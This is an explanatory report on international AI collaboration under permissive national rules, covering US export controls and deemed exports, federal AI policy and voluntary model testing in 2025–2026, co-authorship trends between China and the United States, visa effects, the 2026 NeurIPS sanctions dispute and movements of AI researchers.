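# International collaboration in AI under permissive national rules: research, talent, business, export controls and safety standards

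## What permissive rules and open borders mean for AI

In artificial intelligence (AI), scientists in different countries write papers together, engineers move abroad for work, investors buy foreign start-ups, and nearly everyone who trains a large model depends on chips designed or made in another country. Governments influence this collaboration through two kinds of law. Some laws impose requirements on domestic developers, such as testing a model before release or disclosing how they trained it. Others control what may enter or leave the country. A government can loosen one kind without loosening the other. In 2025 the United States removed requirements on its own AI developers but kept strict limits on which foreign companies could buy the chips those developers use.

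### Two dimensions

A *permissive regime* is a national policy that places few binding duties on AI developers in the country. *Open borders*, for AI, means few legal limits on people, papers, capital, chips, computing services and models entering or leaving. In everyday debate, people call both "openness", which is confusing because a developer in a permissive country may be free to train and release almost any model and still need a government licence to ship a rack of chips to a customer abroad. The two dimensions combine in four ways, each with a rough real example.

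| | Borders mostly open | Borders restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Few binding duties at home | Singapore | United States (federal level) |
| Many binding duties at home | European Union | China |

Each of the four fits badly in some respect. The United States is permissive only at the federal level, since several states have their own AI laws, and some of California's are already in force. The American border is also selective. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, calls the United States an extreme example of a country that limits a rival's access to the inputs of AI, including chips, personal data and capital. That rival is China, and Washington promotes sales to most other countries. The law firm Akin Gump, in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, describes an American AI Exports Program, created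 in July 2025 to spread "full-stack" American AI technology around the world. So "restricted" describes the border much better for China than for Britain, although a federal order of June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from two Claude models applied more widely.

The European Union imposes many binding duties on AI, chiefly through its AI Act. *The United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) contrasts European law with American practice because European law classifies AI by the risk of the application and does not target particular countries. Foreign chips and models can mostly enter the EU, but transfers of personal data out of it are more restricted. The EU's data protection regulation lets data flow freely only to countries whose safeguards the EU has judged adequate, and Aaronson counts only fifteen of these by 2024.

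China is the closest fit. Its government has long filtered the internet at the border, and in September 2022 it added security assessments for certain volumes and kinds of outgoing data. Aaronson reports that in 2023 it restricted the export of "important" data without clearly defining the term, and that some foreign firms still could not tell what the term covered after it eased the rules in March 2024. The fit is imperfect because Chinese companies also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters leave the country freely and can be downloaded, run and modified by anyone.

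Singapore has no general AI statute and relies on voluntary guidance, and foreign firms and staff can enter and leave relatively easily. But a small state's openness depends partly on other countries. American companies design most of the advanced chips in Singapore's data centres, so American law affects who there may buy them. Japan is the other candidate for the cell. Its 2025 AI law sets no penalties for developers, but Japan restricts exports of chip-making equipment, which places it closer to the right-hand column.

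### How AI development crosses borders

A country can let research papers cross its border freely while blocking chips. The legal tools differ a good deal between such channels, so it helps to consider each one separately.

| Channel | What crosses | Main legal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Findings, methods, code in print | Exclusions in export law for published information and fundamental research |
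| People | Skills, and whatever a newcomer learns on the job | Visas; the deemed-export rule |
| Companies and capital | Ownership of a firm and its technology | Government screening of investments and takeovers |
| Chips | Hardware | Export licences, by destination, use and buyer |
| Rented computing | Use of chips that stay where they are (remote access) | Licences for the chips' delivery; control over the renter is weaker |
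| Closed models | Answers from a model that stays on its developer's servers | The developer's terms of access; sometimes a government order |
| Open weights | The model itself, as a file | The exclusion for published information |

If a government closes one channel of collaboration but leaves a substitute open, some of the activity will probably move there. A company that cannot import chips may rent them abroad, and a laboratory that cannot get a visa for an engineer may open an office where the engineer lives.

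### How American export controls work

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to certain places, people or uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the main American controls on commercial products, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter has to determine whether the regulations cover the item and, if so, whether the transfer needs a licence. Much ordinary software is covered, or "subject to the EAR", but leaves the country without a licence.

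BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States "in any manner", so emailing a file counts. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person *inside* the United States also counts. The law treats this *deemed export* as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This part of the definition does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs and people cannot easily read.

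Two exclusions keep most science outside these export controls. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online regulations (eCFR), excludes unclassified technology or software from the EAR once its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Release through journals, libraries, open conferences or public websites qualifies. So does sending a manuscript to foreign co-authors or reviewers, if the authors intend to make it public on acceptance. The wording also seems to cover an open-weight model that a developer posts on a public site, at least where the licence does not restrict passing the file on. Files for making firearms and some encryption software remain controlled even when published, but the section makes no such exception for AI.

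The other exclusion, in BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, covers the results of research in science, engineering or mathematics that researchers ordinarily publish and share, provided they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* treat research intended for publication as fundamental even if no journal accepts it. BIS has also confirmed that collaboration that stays within fundamental research cannot fall under the licensing requirements of the Entity List, the government's register of foreign bodies that need a licence to receive American items.

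This exclusion has two limits that matter for AI. First, it covers the results of research but not the technology used to produce them, so a university group that borrows a company's controlled technology for an open project may still need a licence to show it to a foreign member. Second, a laboratory that decides to keep a result proprietary loses the exclusion, and the result becomes subject to the EAR. An AI company that stops publishing its training methods therefore brings them within reach of export law, even if its reasons are purely commercial.

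An engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa might join a company laboratory in California that designs AI chips. She can read a paper that her colleagues presented at an open conference, because it is published and the export regulations do not cover it. She could have read the same paper in Shanghai. The company's unpublished production technology for an advanced chip is on the control list. If she reads it, the company has exported the technology to China, even if no file leaves the building, and it needed a licence first. The technology can also be released to her without her reading anything. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, written for staff at a research laboratory in the same state, includes conversation and hands-on training in its examples of a release.

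The answer would change if she had since become a permanent resident of Canada, because the law would then treat the release as an export to Canada. If she held an American green card, there would be no deemed export, because the rule exempts lawful permanent residents and certain protected individuals, as the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* notes. The rule therefore most affects recent arrivals with temporary visas.

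Whether hardware needs an export licence depends on where it is going, what it will be used for and who is buying it. BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a licence when the exporter knows that an item will go, for example, into a supercomputer in China or a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. These *end-use controls* can cover ordinary components that would need no licence for another customer. The section's February 2025 text also covers buyers outside China that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a listed country.

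That list is Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations*, by the law firm Fenwick, includes China, Russia, Iraq and Venezuela among its examples. Macau is not a member, but the chip rules name it alongside the group. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the State Department's list of embargoed countries prevails wherever it differs from Group D:5, so a decision about arms sales can change who may buy AI chips. BIS (2026) removed Cambodia from the group in February 2026, a little over three months after the White House announced the end of the arms embargo on the country.

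In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and moved part of the older headquarters rule into it. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the new system's requirements, and for the next year exporters were unsure whether the older rule still applied. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that the November 2023 licence requirement still covers a subsidiary of a Chinese company anywhere outside the United States, as the law firm Crowell & Moring summarises in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). For example, a seller of advanced chips needs a licence to supply a data-centre company in São Paulo whose parent is in Shenzhen. A sale to a Brazilian-owned data-centre company on the same street falls under the destination-based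 rules that BIS has chosen not to enforce.

BIS can approve exports that require a licence, but in practice much depends on whether it starts by presuming approval or denial. Under the 2025 text, BIS presumed denial for buyers headquartered in D:5 countries and approval for buyers from the United States and close partners. BIS has also loosened some controls. A January 2026 rule, printed in the Federal Register, added case-by-case review for some chips while keeping the presumption of denial for others.

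### Federal policy towards American developers

Since January 2025, the United States has moved towards placing fewer duties on AI developers at home. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on safe and trustworthy AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. He also issued Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which called for a national AI Action Plan. The White House released the plan in July 2025.

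The states were the remaining source of binding rules. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, instead directed federal agencies to look for state laws that conflict with national policy, challenge them in court and attach conditions to some federal funding, with exemptions for laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the states' own purchasing. The law firm Pillsbury reported that by June 2026 the Justice Department had joined a suit by the developer xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

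By then, the hacking capabilities of new models had led the government to resume some involvement in testing. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and has the director of the National Security Agency determine which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and under section 3(c) the order does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

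Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026), as one would expect when companies can decline the review. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saw gaps in this voluntary approach: a major developer might stay out, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also compared the order's treatment of advanced models to that of dual-use goods under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which several dozen states coordinate export controls. It asked Congress to consider the voluntary scheme alongside the administration's other approach that summer, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model.

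Outsiders had trouble judging the framework because they could not read it. On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the president to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. An executive order of the same day told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the accord. Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign. Each signatory agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an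 independent board committee oversee the whole process. The accord is unenforceable and, as Business Standard pointed out in *US AI accord*, names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the administration's terms to the industry as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

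### Common standards, and three claims about openness

Countries can arrive at common safety standards in two ways. Under *harmonisation* they adopt the same rule or technical standard, so that a model undergoes the same cyber test in Tokyo and Brussels. Under *mutual recognition* they keep different rules and accept each other's tests or certificates. Mutual recognition requires less legislation but more trust, because each government relies on an examiner it does not control. The EU's adequacy decisions on data are similar but one-sided. They treat a foreign country's privacy law as good enough without changing it. The European Commission proposes each decision, the European Data Protection Board gives an opinion, the member states' representatives approve the proposal, and the Commission adopts it.

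Countries can align their rules or recognise each other's only if they have rules in the first place. International collaboration therefore depends partly on domestic policy, which leads to the last of three common claims about openness in AI.

One claim is that openness increases collaboration. Every visa, licence or review adds cost and delay, and Aaronson argues that policies that discriminate against foreigners also erode trust between nations over time. The best short counterargument is that a smaller group can share more, because its members might show each other things that none of them would publish. In a late-2024 article, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, described a "strategy of control" that would keep the most advanced AI within a group of close American allies, roughly the Five Eyes intelligence partners plus countries such as Japan, the Netherlands and South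 Korea. A government that has already opened its border has also given up a bargaining chip, and Carnegie found that some promoters of international safety standards want to use access to American technology as one.

A second claim is that *openness weakens export controls*, because each open channel may offer a way around a closed one, and advanced hardware abroad is easier for a host government or a spy to get at. Advocates of what Carnegie calls a "strategy of diffusion" reply that selling generously to most countries makes refusing a few effective, since controls work only while foreigners want what America sells. If America refuses too many customers, they will pay someone else to build a substitute, as may have happened when American limits on commercial satellites helped rival space industries grow. Carnegie's more recent example was Saudi Arabia, which faced restrictions on American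 chips, expanded its joint ventures with Chinese companies and put $400 million into the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI.

Much of that disagreement is about timing, so people can accept every fact in the previous paragraph and still take either side. Those who favour control tend to expect sudden breakthroughs within a few years, which would make even a short lead worth a lot of lost business. Those who favour diffusion more often expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would give a shut-out country plenty of time to find another supplier.

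The third claim is that *light rules at home make common safety standards harder to reach*. The American arrangements of 2026 give it some support, because a foreign regulator cannot copy a classified benchmark and would struggle to recognise audits that six companies may each conduct by a different method. The opposite case is that a government with no AI statute has nothing to amend, so it can join a voluntary international standard quickly, and that large developers will use the same practices in every market they serve. History gives this some support too. Carnegie observed that American organisations led the world in publishing fairly detailed frameworks for managing AI risk, and no federal law required them to do so. A regulator dropping its own test because it accepts a result from another country would count for most here, since joint statements are much easier to produce.

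## Research papers written across borders

Scientific papers list their authors' institutions, so anyone can count how often people in different countries write papers together. This makes co-authorship the best-documented form of international collaboration in AI. It is also among the least regulated, because American export rules exclude published research. China and the United States have written more AI papers with each other than any other pair of countries since 2008, and the number of these papers kept rising until at least 2021. But it rose more slowly than expected, given how much international work both countries do.

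### Measuring collaboration between countries of different sizes

Raw counts of joint papers mostly reflect how large the countries are. In 2021, Italian researchers wrote 198 AI papers with colleagues in France, and Tunisian researchers wrote 52. But France accounted for almost 15% of Tunisia's 352 international collaborations that year, and only about 5% of Italy's 3,630.

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) use this example in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* to explain why they needed a better measure. They collected about two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly publications. For each year they built a network linking countries whose researchers wrote papers together, with each link weighted by the number of joint papers. A second network records how often each country's papers cite those of every other country.

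They then compared each year's real network with 500 random ones. In the random networks every country keeps, on average, its real number of partner countries and its real total of joint papers, but chance decides who works with whom. The average over the 500 networks gives an expected number of joint papers for each pair of countries, and the pair's score is

z = (observed joint papers − expected joint papers) / standard deviation in the random networks.

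If the random networks gave two countries 100 joint papers on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and the countries actually wrote 150, their score would be 2.5. Gallo and colleagues call a tie significant if its score averages more than 2 from 2017 to 2021.

By this test the United States has significant ties with 46 countries across South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. China has significant ties with only 17, mostly neighbours or places with long-standing links to it, such as Pakistan, Vietnam and Hong Kong, although its total number of international collaborations is similar to that of the United States. The tie between China and the United States is not significant. Their joint papers have increased since the 1990s, but the expected number has increased faster, so the score has fallen further below zero since 2000. Citations between the two countries show the same pattern. The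 result also held with two other ways of building the random networks.

Part of the shortfall may reflect China finding other partners. The expected number of joint papers depends on how many each country writes with all its partners, so when Chinese researchers write more papers with Pakistan, the expected number with the United States also rises, even if nobody has dropped an American co-author. The gap also began to widen in the early 2000s, long before the US government started investigating scientists with Chinese links or restricting advanced chips, so those policies cannot have started it.

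Britain and Germany have grown closer to the United States and further from China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan have done the reverse, although India's tie with the United States remains significant. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel have grown closer to both. Gallo and colleagues hope that these doubly connected countries can keep knowledge moving between the two sides and stop AI regulation from fragmenting. That is plausible, but they measured only papers and citations, which don't show whether a country with co-authors in both China and the United States is more likely to get the two governments to accept a common safety test.

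### A falling share of a growing total

The collaboration data in that study end in 2021, before the American chip controls of October 2022 and the EU's AI Act. More recent figures tend to use a simpler measure, the share of a country's papers that have a foreign co-author. China's share is falling, which Wagner (2026), in the draft conference paper *The Securitization of Science*, attributes largely to growth in China's domestic research. Her totals cover all of science, not just AI. The last two rows below are calculated from those totals.

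| China's scientific papers | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 604,000 | 1,310,000 |
| Authors in China only | 464,000 | 1,080,000 |
| With a foreign co-author | 140,000 | 230,000 |
| Share with a foreign co-author | 23% | 18% |

Papers with a foreign co-author increased by almost two-thirds, but purely domestic papers more than doubled, so the international share fell. (The draft gives the growth in total output as 54%, which does not match its own totals. They imply about 117%.)

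Between 2018 and 2022 the share fell in all 20 fields that Wagner could analyse, by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. Computer science, the closest of these fields to AI, was in the group that lost least, between 3 and 6 points. Psychology, nursing and dentistry, which raise few security concerns, were among those that lost most. This suggests that American security policy did not drive the fall, since it would be expected to cause the steepest drops in fields with military uses.

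Wagner's argument is compatible with the finding about the United States and China. Her figures include foreign partners of every nationality, so if a Chinese engineer replaces an American co-author with a British one, the share stays the same. Gallo and colleagues calculate their baseline from international papers only, so growth in purely Chinese papers does not affect it. China could easily be publishing more papers at home, more with foreigners overall, and fewer with Americans than its size would suggest.

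*An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, by WIRED's Knight, found that 141 papers at the conference, one of the largest in machine learning, involved collaboration between American and Chinese laboratories. In 2024 the figure was 134 of 4,497 papers, so the share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. Collaboration had not collapsed, but changes this small could be chance, and some papers were probably misclassified because WIRED used an AI coding tool, OpenAI's Codex, to go through them.

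For *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) divided 106,622 full-length papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024 into five subfields, including computer vision and machine learning. In machine learning, the international share fell in 2020–2024, and they link this to less collaboration between the United States and China. They also cite Stanford University's AI Index, in which joint papers by the two countries roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in 2021.

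Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from another database and found that US–China collaboration in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Her result and the AI Index figure both suggest that rapid growth ended around 2019 or 2020. The pandemic stopped most travel to China at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of policy.

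China's output of AI publications has kept growing. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts its share of the world total at 36% in 2025, compared with 12% for the United States. Chinese researchers now have many more good collaborators to choose from within their own country.

Joint papers attract more citations. Wagner uses a measure in which 1.0 is the world average for papers in the same field and year. China's papers with foreign co-authors scored between 1.72 and 1.86 from 2018 to 2022. Its domestic papers scored 0.85 in 2018 and about 1.01 by 2024–25, although the most recent papers have had little time to be cited. In AI, Gallo and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by AlShebli and three co-authors, which found that American and Chinese researchers produce more influential work together.

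It is less clear how much of this advantage comes from the collaboration itself. Strong researchers find foreign partners more easily, and they would probably attract more citations anyway. When a paper has authors in two countries, their colleagues in both are also likely to read it. So one should not expect a government to double the impact of an average paper by finding its author a collaborator abroad.

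### What happened when China dropped a visa requirement

A better test of whether openness causes collaboration is to compare countries whose citizens gain easier entry with countries whose citizens do not. China made this comparison possible when it began admitting citizens of selected countries visa-free, without asking for the same in return. It started with France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Malaysia in December 2023, then added six more European countries in March 2024 and Australia, New Zealand and Poland in July.

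Cai, Liu and Wang (2025), in *How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration*, compared these 15 countries with 66 others that the policy did not cover, some of which already had mutual visa waivers with China. They counted the papers that researchers in each country wrote with colleagues in China and posted each month from July 2023 to November 2024 on arXiv, a public server where scientists share papers before peer review. They used difference-in-differences, a method that measures how much more the count changed in the 15 countries than in the others after the policy began. It removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as Germany having more scientists than Hungary, and of changes that affected all countries in the same month.

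The estimated effect was 0.134 on a roughly logarithmic scale, or about 14% more joint papers. A country with the sample average of 25 joint papers a month would gain three or four. Direct flights to China also increased, and foreign arrivals rose by about 1,700 per country per month, so easier travel is a plausible explanation.

The effect was larger for countries far from China and for those with weaker research systems, where the estimate was 0.243. For nearby countries and those with strong research systems, the estimates were positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The effect was also smaller where researchers were already writing conference papers together.

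The study covers every subject on arXiv, including physics and mathematics, so it does not show how the policy affected AI research. The gain for AI may well have been smaller, since much AI research takes place in countries with strong research systems and researchers usually publish it at conferences. The United States was also not on the visa-free list.

The exact number is also open to doubt. The estimated rise was already statistically significant in the first month after the policy began, but people rarely meet, do research and post a paper that quickly, so some of the early papers must have been under way already. Airlines may also have been restoring flights to Europe after the pandemic regardless of the policy, and those flights could explain part of the rise. Cai and colleagues report a check using biology papers from a different server, but its coefficient, standard error and measure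 of fit are identical to those of the main result, which looks like a copying mistake. Their other checks give estimates between 0.11 and 0.16. On balance, the study supports the claim that an open border modestly increases collaboration, mostly for countries that had little of it before.

### The China Initiative

The United States made collaboration with China riskier without changing the rules on publishing. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, in 2018 and ended it in 2022. According to The Wire China, the programme came to target mainly scholars of Chinese heritage.

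Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, compared 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. The two groups looked alike before 2019. Afterwards, those with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal research funding a year than the others. By the end of 2021, 92% of them were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others.

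Many of these scientists changed their research topics. Changing topics reduced the loss of funding in less sensitive fields, but in the most exposed ones, such as electronics and nanotechnology, scientists who changed topics lost even more. The study covers science, engineering and mathematics as a whole, and measures the effect of several years of US–China tension, of which the Initiative was one part. Some of the lost funding may reflect fewer applications rather than more rejections, since an earlier survey found that senior scientists had become less likely to apply for federal money.

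*Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) cites a finding by Geng, Wu and Chen that the Initiative substantially reduced joint papers between the United States and China and affected collaboration with other Western countries. The 2026 paper also raises the hypothesis, still unconfirmed, that language models might reduce international co-authorship after 2022. Scientists who are not native English speakers may once have relied on English-speaking co-authors for some of the writing, which a language model can now do.

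Wagner found that China's international share held up best in fields such as computer science, while Li, Ma and colleagues found that departures were concentrated in those same areas, including engineering and computing. These findings can both be true because the two studies count different things. An individual American may leave a field while other people, in America or elsewhere, take over as China's co-authors, so the totals hardly change. Wagner also points out that publication data can't show partnerships that nobody dared to start.

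Wagner also looked for signs of caution in the wording of several thousand computer science papers with Chinese authors, comparing those from before and after 2018. "Surveillance" became 45% less frequent in their titles and abstracts but 17% more frequent worldwide, and "cryptography" fell by 63% compared with 6% worldwide. She interprets this as researchers avoiding words that attract scrutiny. The evidence is weak, because "drone" became more than seven times as frequent in the same papers, and the sample includes papers written entirely in China, whose authors had much less reason to worry about American investigators.

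Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that colleagues worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university said that he is very careful with Chinese counterparts although his research is public. Neither activity would normally need an export licence if the researcher keeps to published work. Prosecutions and lost grants can thus restrict exchanges that export law allows. It is unclear whether this protects American technology. Counts of papers do not measure whether joint work ever helped a Chinese company manage without American chips, and China's foreign collaboration has shrunk least in the fields that most concern Washington.

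### The NeurIPS dispute of 2026

In March 2026 the NeurIPS conference briefly went much further than the law required. The foundation that runs it is based in California and must obey American sanctions, which are separate from export controls. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of "Specially Designated Nationals" (SDNs), people and organisations to whom Americans may not provide services. In *Institutional Eligibility*, the foundation counts peer review, editing and publishing as services, so export law's exclusion for published research does not help an author on this list.

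NeurIPS announced in its conference handbook, released on 23 March, that it could not accept papers from SDNs or their affiliates, but the handbook linked to a search tool that also covers many other sanctioned bodies. Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026) reported that the policy effectively barred the technology company Huawei, a former sponsor of the conference, and the chip maker SMIC. The policy applied at submission, whereas earlier restrictions had usually come up case by case after a paper was accepted, according to a Caixin report relayed by 聯合新聞網's *AI頂級會議拒受制裁機構論文 中國多家學會抗議*.

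Chinese scientific bodies responded within days, as the Chinese state media outlet Global Times reported in *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS or reviewing for it. The Chinese Association of Automation joined the boycott the next day. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped funding travel to the conference and announced that papers accepted there in 2026 would not count as representative work in its evaluations.

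The same day, NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and corrected the link. It now bars only SDNs and those it reasonably believes to be affiliated with them, and accepts institutions on OFAC's other lists. (The corrected page still wrongly places OFAC in the State Department.) Accounts differ on whether this readmits Huawei and SMIC. Caixin counted both as SDNs, whereas *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a personal analysis, treats both as free to submit. The second reading fits better with the foundation's explanation that its link had covered too much.

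The American restriction lasted four days, but CAST kept its countermeasures. In April one Chinese scientist who had helped run past conferences told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. This mattered to the conference because in 2025 China had overtaken the United States in papers presented there, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor.

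Some researchers proposed moving the NeurIPS foundation out of the United States, The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports. Moving only the event would not be enough, because the organisers would still be under American law. The main 2026 meeting is already in Sydney, which may mean some participants don't need an American visa. The legal restrictions can be relaxed, as in 2004, when OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. Yasser Roudi of King's College London, who was born in Iran, thought NeurIPS should at least have disclosed whether it had asked for an exemption. CAST and other national bodies approached the organisers of China's AI conferences to discuss how those conferences could compete.

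## Where AI researchers work and whether they can move

AI researchers need a visa to take a job abroad, and some Chinese engineers now also need permission to leave. About two-thirds of the leading AI researchers who work in the United States took their first degree in another country, compared with about 3% of those who work in China. American AI therefore depends much more on immigration than Chinese AI does. Even so, the US government has tried since September 2025 to charge employers $100,000 for each skilled worker they bring in from abroad, although courts have blocked the fee. China has been trying to attract foreign scientists while making it harder for its own to leave.

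### Where researchers studied and where they work

The most detailed data on AI careers come from the NeurIPS conference. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (September 2026), traces where 10,280 authors at the 2025 conference, about 40% of the total, had studied and where they worked. It continues a series that the think tank MacroPolo began with the 2019 conference and repeated in 2022. Throughout the series, country of origin means the country of a person's first degree.

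| NeurIPS authors in the sample | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, share working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The 2019 column comes from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, also for Carnegie. Their figures for 2022 are slightly different, with 42% of the sample working in the United States and 28% in China. By that count, the American share fell by 8 percentage points over the next three years instead of 12, but China still overtook the United States.

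The 2025 percentages imply that only about 3% of the researchers working in China took their first degree elsewhere, which is one measure of how much the country depends on foreigners. Of every 1,000 researchers, about 570 took their first degree in China, and 69% of these, or 393, work there. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* puts China's share of the workforce at 40.6%, or 406 of the 1,000. The remaining 13 therefore took their first degree outside China.

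Of the 1,000 researchers, 130 took their first degree at an American university, and 116 of these (89%) work in the United States. In total, 342 work there, so the other 226, about two-thirds, took their first degree abroad. Even if the other 14 American graduates had stayed, the foreign-educated share would still be about 63%.

This calculation works only if all the percentages describe the same people, and they seem to. The Carnegie Endowment reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. Applying the rounded percentages to 10,280 people gives 2,179 and 1,686, about as close as rounding allows. The match also shows that "net gain" here means the number of people working in a country minus the number who took their first degree there, so it includes somebody who moved to California in 2008, not just arrivals in 2025.

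The same applies to the study's most quoted ratio. For every 30 researchers with a Chinese first degree who work in the United States, one researcher with an American first degree works in China. In 2022 the ratio was 46 to 1.

The Economist did its own count, using a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors. Its article, carried by La Nación as *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*, reports that about 35% of authors at American institutions had an American first degree and about the same share had a Chinese one. The first figure is close to the 34% that Carnegie's numbers imply. The two counts agree less well on China's share of all first degrees. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) reports that The Economist put it at 51%. Differences of a few points between years are therefore weak evidence of a real change.

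China's share of the AI research workforce almost quadrupled between 2019 and 2025 with hardly any foreign recruits. About 97% of the researchers working there had a Chinese first degree in each of the three years measured. The United States depended on foreign researchers slightly less in 2025 than in 2019. In 2019, 31% of its researchers had first degrees from American universities, 27% from Chinese universities, 11% from European universities and 11% from Indian universities.

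Classifying researchers by first degree, however, leaves out their later training, which hides one way China has benefited from other countries' open borders. Yang Zhilin counts as home-educated because he took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He then earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he wrote widely cited papers with leading American researchers. In 2023 he returned to China to found Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

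Yang's route may be becoming less typical. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of about 200 researchers who had written papers for DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025. More than half had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of them had returned to China.

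The NeurIPS data also miss people who don't publish, including researchers at companies that keep their work secret. Several American companies with the most advanced models have become more secretive, and evidence from inside them is patchy. A leaked list suggested that half the original members of Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory came from China. The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, but its list included marketing, design and management staff. The next edition of the NeurIPS data could also miss Chinese scientists who stay away from the conference for political reasons.

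### Keeping researchers while losing share

Although the American share has fallen, Sheehan and Zhuang found that few Chinese researchers have left the United States. The original 2019 sample of 675 authors included 100 people with first degrees from China who worked or studied at American institutions. Six years later, 87 of them were still at such institutions, ten worked in China and three were in other countries.

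Of the 87 who stayed in the United States, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. The ten who returned to China include two start-up founders, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors at top universities, so they may have disproportionate influence. Because the group had only 100 people, the true retention rate could easily be six or seven percentage points above or below 87%. The rate still looks close to the historical norm, since about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate have stayed long term.

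Retention is measured by tracking the same people over time, whereas the national shares compare different groups of authors. Suppose a country employs 50 of the world's 100 leading researchers. A few years later there are 200, because many more students have qualified. If the country keeps all 50 and hires 20 of the newcomers, its share falls from 50% to 35% even though none of its researchers have left.

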